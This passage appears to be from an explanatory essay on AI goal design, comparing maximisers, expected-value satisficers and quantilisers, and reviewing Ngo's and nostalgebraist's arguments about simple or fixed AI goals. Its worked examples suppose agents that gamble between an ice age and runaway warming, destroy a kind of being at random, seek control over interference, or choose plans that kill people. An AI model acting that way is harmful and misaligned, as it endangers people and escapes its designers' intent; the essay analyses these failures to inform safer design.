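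For longer tasks, the agent first works out the smallest and largest expected totals it can achieve from each situation. If the target lies between them, the agent can always find one action that tends to fall short and another that tends to overshoot, and mix them in the right proportions. It then adjusts its target to the resulting situation. This provably works whenever the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target is achievable.

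A maximiser usually has only one best plan, but an enormous number of plans can achieve a target average. The designer can therefore ask the agent to choose a plan that changes the world very little or avoids unusual actions. Without such a request, the result can be disastrous. For example, an agent told to restore the Earth's old average temperature could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right average.

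The same thing can happen with A and B. An even split of 100 units is worth 99.5. A coin toss between making only A, worth 100, and making only B, worth 99, also has an expected value of 99.5. An agent aiming for an expected value of 99.5 could choose either, so it might keep both kinds or destroy one at random. Telling it to reduce the spread of its results would rule out the toss, but would also restore its reason to control everything that might interfere.

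The researchers also assume that programmers write the decision rule by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. Developers don't build language models this way, so the method would need either a new kind of AI or a planner that used a language model only as a source of knowledge.

### Whether AI systems would have simple or fixed goals

All these designs assume that somebody chooses how an agent decides and what it pursues, but training might determine both instead. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that as minds become more intelligent, they compress their representations of the world more. These representations include goals, so a very intelligent AI's goals should become simple too. He finds it striking that some philosophers, after long reflection, come to care at least somewhat about filling the universe with hedonium.

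Ngo's critics think he uses "compressed" in two senses. A network that recognises dogs turns a million pixels into a single signal, "dog", which is a compressed description of the picture. But the network needs a huge number of parameters to do this, so the rule connecting pictures to the signal is complicated, and a goal defined by that signal would be just as complicated. Another critic saw no reason for a capable mind with plenty of memory to simplify its goals when this made it worse at achieving them. And philosophers who defend hedonium still listen to complex music and raise families.

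Ngo could reply that only the signal matters to an agent that already has the network. But flourishing might then be as simple for the agent as paperclips. His argument also concerns description length, not linearity. Even if every advanced AI had a goal it could represent briefly, that goal might be to keep many kinds of mind in existence.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that advanced AI would have a fixed goal, and calls an agent that has one a "wrapper-mind", because the unchangeable goal wraps around all its other abilities. People aren't obviously like this, since they think about what they want and sometimes change their minds. Ruthenis disagrees, and thinks most people may be equivalent to wrapper-minds whose fixed goal leaves them room to grow. The utopia-maximiser's character could likewise change as long as its utility function didn't.

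If nostalgebraist is right, the classic scenario of an agent copying one thing until the stars burn out is less likely. But if an AI's goals drift, they could move away from human interests as easily as towards them. A designer who gets a fixed goal right can at least rely on it.

### Two functions and two kinds of agent

Dividing a budget of 100 units between A and B shows how the two explanations are related. The simple function adds the welfare in each kind, and the richer one adds the square roots of those amounts. People usually split the resources about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5 units. One agent maximises, and the other draws from the top 1% of the plans people usually make.

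| | Maximiser | Quantiliser with familiar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Linear total | B gets nothing | B gets about 37 units |
| Square root for each kind | B gets about 49.7 units | B gets about 49.7 units |

In this table, the function is mostly at fault. Changing it saves B completely, whichever agent uses it, while limiting the search helps only because people's habits happen to favour B.

The next case adds an error to both functions. They count each unit of resources spent on kind C as producing 1,000 units of welfare, although C consists of recordings of happy people, which are worth nothing. The linear maximiser makes only C. The maximiser with square roots does almost as badly, giving C about 99.8 units and A and B about 0.1 each. If only one familiar plan in a million involves C, the quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan with either function.

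A richer utility function therefore corrects a known fault, the preference for a single kind, but leaves a maximiser exposed to faults that nobody has noticed. Limiting the search gives some protection against these unnoticed faults, provided that ordinary behaviour rarely triggers them.

The difference matters most for people who already exist. Neither function gives any agent a reason to keep a particular person, because replacing one A with another leaves both scores unchanged. A quantiliser would still rarely replace people, because people rarely do that to one another. But it could be up to 100 times as likely to do so as the people it learned from, so if one in 200 of their plans involved killing someone, the agent might choose such a plan half the time.
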